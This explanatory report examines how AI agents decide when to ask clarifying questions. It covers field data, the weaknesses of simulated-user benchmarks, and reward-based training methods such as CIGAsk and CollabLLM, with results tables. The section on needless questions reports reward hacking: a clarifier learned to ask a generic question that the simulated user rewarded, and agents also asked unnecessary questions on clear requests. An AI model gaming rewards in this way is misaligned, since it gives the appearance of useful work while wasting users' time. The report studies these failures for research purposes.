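Experiments on incomplete requests can't show how often agents stop to ask questions during ordinary work. The best field data come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which analysed millions of interactions with the company's models. On the most complex goals, Claude Code asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns, while people interrupted it in 7.1%, according to the software company Cosmic. A caption reprinted by MarketNews gives the sample as 500,000 interactive sessions.

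The 16.4% figure is much higher than the 3% that Baumann and colleagues found in SWE-chat, probably mainly because the 16.4% covers only the hardest goals. The two studies may also define a request for clarification differently.

Few of the stops were about vague requests. Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents?* lists the most common reasons as offering a choice between approaches (35%), gathering diagnostic information (21%) and clarifying a vague request (13%). If that 13% also holds for the hardest goals, Claude Code asked what a vague request meant in about 2% of turns on those goals.

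People interrupted for different reasons, most often to supply missing technical context (32%). By the same rough arithmetic, that is also about 2% of turns on the hardest goals, so users volunteered information the agent lacked about as often as the agent asked what they meant. Some of that context may have been impossible to anticipate, but Claude Code probably should have asked for some of it.

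These figures don't show whether Claude Code asks often enough, because nobody knows how many of the requests were unclear. Users may also rely on its questions more as they gain experience, because once they stop approving each step, a question may be the only sign during the job that the agent is unsure what they want. According to CFA UK, a professional body for investors that reposted the findings, new users let Claude Code work without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so in more than 40%.

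### What simulated users leave out

Nearly all the experimental results depend on a user who knows the answer and gives it at once. Vijayvargiya and colleagues' simulated user even knew which files needed changing, though someone reporting a software problem usually wouldn't. Li and colleagues' user followed a script with a prepared answer for each expected question. Pu and colleagues' user gave a real answer only when a question concerned the missing information, so the agent could infer from getting one that its question mattered. In practice, an operations manager might be in a meeting, misremember the cutoff, or answer a question the agent didn't ask.

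Real users may also change which agent looks best. In Dai and colleagues' check against real people, three models did about as well on average with either kind of user, but the average hides large differences:

| Model | With real people | With the simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50% | 37% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 43% | 48% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 29% | 42% |

The paper doesn't give the figures for Qwen3.5-9B, but they follow from its averages. GPT-5.4 ranked first with real people and last with the simulated user. Only about 25 people tried each model, so the reversal could be due to chance. Still, matching averages are weak evidence that a simulated user can distinguish good questioners from bad ones.

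Scores also depend on how the simulated user behaves. The simulated user in Dai and colleagues' study normally starts with a rough idea that becomes clearer during the conversation. When the researchers fixed the user's goal from the start, all three models scored higher, and GPT-5.4 needed eight turns instead of ten. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026) tests agents and seven published clarification methods on users who miscommunicate or change their minds without saying so.

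The gaps are artificial too. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared their shortened reports with reports that people had originally written vaguely. The naturally vague reports contained more code, error messages and instructions for reproducing the fault, as well as half-finished sentences. An agent could use such clues to fill a gap without asking, so tests that use the shortened reports may overestimate how much it needs to ask. Li and colleagues had two experts rate the naturalness of 50 of their requests alongside real queries from the programming site Stack Overflow, and the scores were close (4.12 and 4.25 out of 5). But a request can sound natural even if it leaves out something that any real person would have included.

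In most of these tests, the gap is also there from the start, so an agent can do well by asking a batch of questions before it begins. *HiL-Bench* prevents this by including gaps that the agent can discover only as it works, such as contradictory information in the files.

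## Training agents to ask

Developers first train a language model to continue text and then adjust it with rewards. Two common ways of assigning those rewards probably teach agents to guess when a request is unclear.

In one training method, a rater reads a conversation and ranks several possible next messages. Suppose an operations manager has written "Clean up the old customer records". One reply reports that 12,000 customers are now in the archive, while another asks what "clean up" means. The first reply makes the job look finished. The rater can't see how the job would have gone after the question, so they have little reason to rank the question higher.

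In the other, the model earns a reward when its work passes a test, such as when its code runs correctly. These tasks usually come with a complete description, so the model gains nothing by asking questions. If the description does leave something out, a lucky guess earns the same reward as a careful question. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of standard benchmarks.

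### How good the evidence is

The explanation about raters is mostly inference. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) speculates that raters prefer a complete answer based on a presumed meaning to a clarifying question, but it doesn't measure this. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives a single example, judged by a language model rather than a person. A user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. The model judged a reply that made choices the user hadn't asked for, such as dropping common words, more helpful than a reply that asked about the details, even though the first reply contained the wrong solution.

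The evidence about rewarding correct results is better. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trained a small model on questions about financial tables, some of them ambiguous, with a simulated user available to clarify. When they rewarded only a correct final answer, the model asked for clarification on just 9% of the ambiguous questions. Asking would often have helped, but the model never asked at the start of this training, and rewards can't reinforce behavior that a model hardly ever produces.

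Models trained heavily on problems with checkable answers also seem to ask clarifying questions less often. In *Learning to Ask*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) gave several models flawed requests to handle with tools such as weather services. With an ordinary step-by-step prompt, GPT-4 asked the question the researchers expected in 52% to 74% of cases, depending on the flaw. DeepSeek-R1 did so in at most 10%, and o3-mini never did. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. When the researchers told o3-mini to check for missing details, it asked the expected question in 58% to 78% of cases.

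### Judging a question by what follows

Zhang, Knox and Choi let the conversation continue before scoring a question:

1. The model writes several clarifying questions and one direct answer to the same request.
2. Simulated users, one for each meaning of the request, reply to each question.
3. The model gives each user a final answer.
4. A program scores each question by the share of users who get the answer they wanted. It scores the direct answer in the same way, and the direct answer wins any tie.
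5. Training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely.

Suppose five managers send the same message about customer records, but three want the records archived and two want them deleted. Archiving at once satisfies three managers, while asking first could satisfy all five, so training favours asking. If all five want the records archived, the two responses tie and training favours archiving at once.

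The researchers tried this on 1,960 real search queries with three small models. The scores show how closely the answers matched what the users wanted, out of 100:

| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Asks, after imitating example questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Asks, with further training on ratings of single replies | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
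| Asks, with further training on final answers | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Ratings of single replies helped Llama 2 but made little difference to the other two models. This suggests that such ratings are a poor guide to which questions will be useful. The result doesn't show that raters prefer answers over questions, because every candidate in this comparison was a question.

The models in the last three rows always asked. Zhang and colleagues also trained a version that could choose whether to ask, but its choices weren't much better than chance. With Llama 2, it answered 44% of queries directly and scored 24.3, compared with 23.4 when a program picked the same share at random.

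### Looking several turns ahead

CollabLLM applies the same idea to longer conversations. After each possible reply, the program simulates how the conversation might continue and scores the result:

Reward = average of [task score − min(*λ* × length, 1) + engagement score]

The average covers several simulated continuations. The task score might be the share of tests that the finished code passes. Length is the number of tokens the user reads and writes, and *λ* sets its weight. A language model scores engagement. Asking a question adds nothing to the task score at that turn, but it can raise the score of the finished work a turn or two later.

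Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B in this way and compared it with the same model prompted to ask questions. These are the results for one version of the training:

| Task | Ordinary model | Prompted to ask | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents (similarity to the intended text) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code (pass rate) | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Maths (accuracy) | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

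The paper reports an average relative improvement of 18.5% over the prompted model, with absolute gains of between 1.8 and 4 points. Engagement rose more, by 46%, but this is less surprising because engagement was part of the reward.

### Rewarding the information in a reply

Li and colleagues' method, CIGAsk, gives each question its own reward. It uses a copy of the model that stays fixed during training. The program measures how likely this frozen copy thinks the correct answer is, with and without the user's reply:

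Information gained = log P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(correct answer | conversation without the reply)

A log-likelihood is the logarithm of a probability. The change in the correct answer's log-likelihood after the reply is positive if the reply makes that answer more likely, and zero if the reply doesn't affect its probability. The program multiplies this change by 0.3 and adds the result to the reward for the final answer.

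This can't help if the model never asks, so a further reward depends on whether people have labelled the request as ambiguous:

| | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear request | −0.3 | 0 |

Answering a clear request earns no bonus, so the model can't collect one by staying silent on the many clear requests.

In an invented example, the manager asks, "How many old customers do we have?" and means those with no order in 36 months. The correct answer is 12,000. Before any reply, the frozen copy gives that answer a probability of 0.20. If the model asks what makes a customer old, the manager's reply raises the probability to 0.60. The information gained is ln 0.60 − ln 0.20 = 1.10, so the reward for it is 0.3 × 1.10 = 0.33. If the model asks, "Can you tell me more?", the manager says, "I just need the number", and the probability stays at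 0.20.

| What the model does | Final answer | Information | Asking or not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks what "old" means and answers correctly | 1 | 0.33 | +0.3 | 1.63 |
| Asks for "more" and answers wrongly | 0 | 0 | +0.3 | 0.30 |
| Guesses correctly | 1 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.70 |
| Guesses wrongly | 0 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.30 |

The totals are simplified, because in training the program compares several attempts at the same request and rescales the information reward separately from the other two rewards.

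Li and colleagues tested CIGAsk on 1,952 questions from PACIFIC, a collection of questions about financial tables. All the rows below use the same model, Qwen2.5-7B, and the score is the overlap between its answer and the correct one:

| Method | Score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 0.312 | 0% | 0% |
| Prompted to ask every time | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
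| Prompted to choose | 0.481 | 33% | 41% |
| Trained on example conversations | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| Then rewarded for correct answers | 0.683 | 9% | 4% |
| … and for information gained | 0.736 | 17% | 4% |
| … or for asking at the right time | 0.744 | 76% | 17% |
| … or for both (CIGAsk) | 0.795 | 87% | 26% |

The reward for asking at the right time accounts for most of the increase in questions, while the information reward makes the questions more useful. But with the information reward added, the model also asked about 26% of clear requests, up from 17%, possibly because a needless question can still draw out a helpful hint. The information reward for a single question can reach 0.6, twice the penalty for asking when the request is clear.

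About 16% of PACIFIC's questions are ambiguous. If the test questions have the same mix, roughly 60% of CIGAsk's requests for clarification were unnecessary. The method was much better at avoiding unnecessary requests with another model, Gemma 2 9B, which asked for clarification on 81% of ambiguous questions and only 3% of clear ones. On Gemma, CIGAsk scored 0.774, compared with 0.726 reported for an earlier training method, SGP. A version of SGP that knew which questions were ambiguous scored 0.787. These comparisons are approximate because the tests differed and Li and colleagues ran each version of their training only once.

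### Scoring the goal instead of the answer

Deng and colleagues, whose clarifier questions customers on behalf of an agent, also reward information, but they measure something else:

| | CIGAsk | Deng and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| What the reply should make more likely | The correct answer | A written statement of the user's whole goal |
| Which model judges this | A frozen copy | The model in training |
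| How the model learns when to ask | Labels for ambiguous requests | Staying silent earns 0, and a useless question can earn less |

In one example, a customer wants to exchange a pair of shoes. When the clarifier asks how the customer wants to pay, the reply names a gift card and the question scores 0.65. When it asks the customer to confirm the size and colour again, the question scores −0.05. The program averages the score over the length of the goal, so 0.65 means that each word fragment of the goal became, on average, about 1.9 times as likely.

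Measuring the goal suits an agent that has to act, because someone can write down what the manager wants done even when a request like "Clean up the old customer records" has no single correct answer. But a question can earn a reward by drawing out any part of the goal, including details the agent could have looked up. Deng and colleagues instruct the clarifier not to ask about such details.

The two studies differ on whether the scoring model should stay fixed. When Li and colleagues used the model being trained as the judge, CIGAsk's score fell from 0.795 to 0.607, but Deng and colleagues' reward rose steadily with the same arrangement. Deng and colleagues' clarifier only decides whether to ask and writes the question, while Li and colleagues' model also has to answer, which may make its judgments less stable.

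### Can prompting do the same?

Li and colleagues say that prompting alone is not enough, because their prompted models either asked every time or asked vague questions. But Wang and colleagues, who changed only the prompt, report large gains from a method called Ask-when-Needed. Before each tool call, the model checks whether the request supplies everything the tool requires. If something is missing, it asks the user, and if no tool can do the job, it tells the user. The prompt includes examples of each kind of problem.

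Wang and colleagues tested it on 200 requests that they had deliberately made faulty. These are the results for GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning:

| Fault | Asked the expected question | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 52%, then 90% | 34%, then 36% |
| More than one possible meaning | 18%, then 80% | 16%, then 30% |
| Incorrect information | 12%, then 60% | 10%, then 32% |

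Both claims can be true. Ask-when-Needed improved on a model that wasn't told to ask, but GPT-4o still failed about two-thirds of the tasks. With Ask-when-Needed, the missing details were also often easier to spot, because a tool's documentation lists what the tool needs. A model reading a financial table has to notice for itself that the table covers two years and the question doesn't say which.

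The mix of clear and faulty requests also affects how well asking works. Every request in the table above was faulty, so a model that asked every time would have lost little. On PACIFIC, where most questions are clear, asking every time led to very poor results. Wang and colleagues also tested 200 clear requests, and success barely changed (from 54% to 51% for GPT-4o), but they don't report how many needless questions the models asked.

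A prompt can therefore make a model ask more questions, but it less reliably teaches the model when to ask. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) similarly found that some prompting methods made conversations more efficient, while others made models better at working out what the user meant. Li and colleagues used a much smaller model than GPT-4o and didn't try Ask-when-Needed, so a detailed prompt might have done better than the ones they tested.

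### Does the skill transfer?

When Li and colleagues say that CIGAsk transfers across datasets, they mostly mean that the same settings worked when they trained a new model on each one. Training on one kind of task and testing on another is harder.

Deng and colleagues trained their clarifier with one agent, only on retail tasks, and then paired it with five agents. Average success rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, and jobs took only 0.3 more steps. On airline tasks, which were not in the clarifier's training, success rose from 24.5% to 29.9%. None of the five agents did worse on the airline tasks, though there were few such tasks.

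Trinh and colleagues used two kinds of task, database queries and software repairs, and each task had three to five gaps. After they trained Qwen3 32B on 120 tasks of one kind, it asked better questions on both kinds. The gains were smaller on the kind it hadn't trained on, and each test had only 30 tasks.

CollabLLM shows that a model's habit of asking clarifying questions can transfer to a new task better than its judgment of when to ask. After training on coding conversations, the model was tested on questions about short passages. It asked for clarification on about 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but also on about 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%.

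There is less evidence from real users. Wu and colleagues had 201 people write a document with one of three assistants. People using the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied than those using the ordinary model and took 10.4% less time. They took 15.6% less time than people using the prompted model, which often asked unnecessary questions. Some complained that the trained model asked them to repeat things they had already said. People expect to discuss details when writing a blog post, and every participant had to stay for at least eight turns. Someone who has handed over a job and left may have less patience for questions. In Dai and colleagues' study, training improved results with simulated shoppers but gave no clear gain on the five products that people had also tried.

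Poor replies from the simulated user during training also hurt performance. Li and colleagues replaced their simulated user, GPT-4o, with a much smaller model. In a check of eight conversations, the smaller model's reply matched the intended meaning only once. The agent trained with it asked for clarification on 46% of ambiguous questions instead of 87%, and its score fell to 0.677.

### Earning rewards with needless questions

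A model can learn to ask whatever earns reward. In early experiments, Deng and colleagues' clarifier kept asking, "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" The simulated customer responded with the next part of its goal, so the clarifier earned high rewards and never learned to ask a specific question. The researchers fixed this with a stricter simulated customer that answered vague questions with "No, that's all" or "Just do what I asked."

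Penalties for useless questions have to be the right size. Trinh and colleagues' reward adds 0.3 for a question about a real gap and subtracts 0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it adds the share of gaps that the agent asked about. In a task with four gaps, each one found is worth 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55, which more than offsets the penalty for five useless questions. The trained model's questions did become more relevant, but the reward alone doesn't guarantee that.

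If the penalty is too high, the model goes back to guessing. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026), which scores models on how well they resolve ambiguity, therefore penalizes early mistakes less. It divides the penalty for an irrelevant question by *κ*ⁿ, where *n* is the number of the user's preferences still unknown and *κ* is between 2 and 3. With *κ* = 2, an irrelevant question receives an eighth of the full penalty when three preferences are unknown, and half when only one is.

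Another approach is to reward agents for asking questions that matter to the task and that the user can answer. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a small model trained this way for software problems. According to a language model judge, it matched GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions, though it could ask them in only one turn.

### Working without help

A model that learns to ask could become worse at working alone. Li and colleagues tested this by making CIGAsk answer general-knowledge questions directly. It scored 56.2 on one set and 25.9 on another, compared with 54.0 and 25.1 for the model before training. When it was free to ask, it did so on 5.6% of the questions in the first set and 9.4% in the second.

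Zhang and colleagues trained separate models to ask questions and to answer after a reply. When they merged each pair into one model, scores fell by 1.9 to 4.1 points, although the merged models still did better than ones that never asked. Deng and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving the agent unchanged and training only the clarifier.

These tests involve short answers, which require much less independent work than a long job. An agent trained to ask might stop halfway through a migration to check something it could have looked up. Trinh and colleagues' results can't show whether training causes such needless questions, because the researchers deliberately chose tasks that agents could almost never finish without asking.
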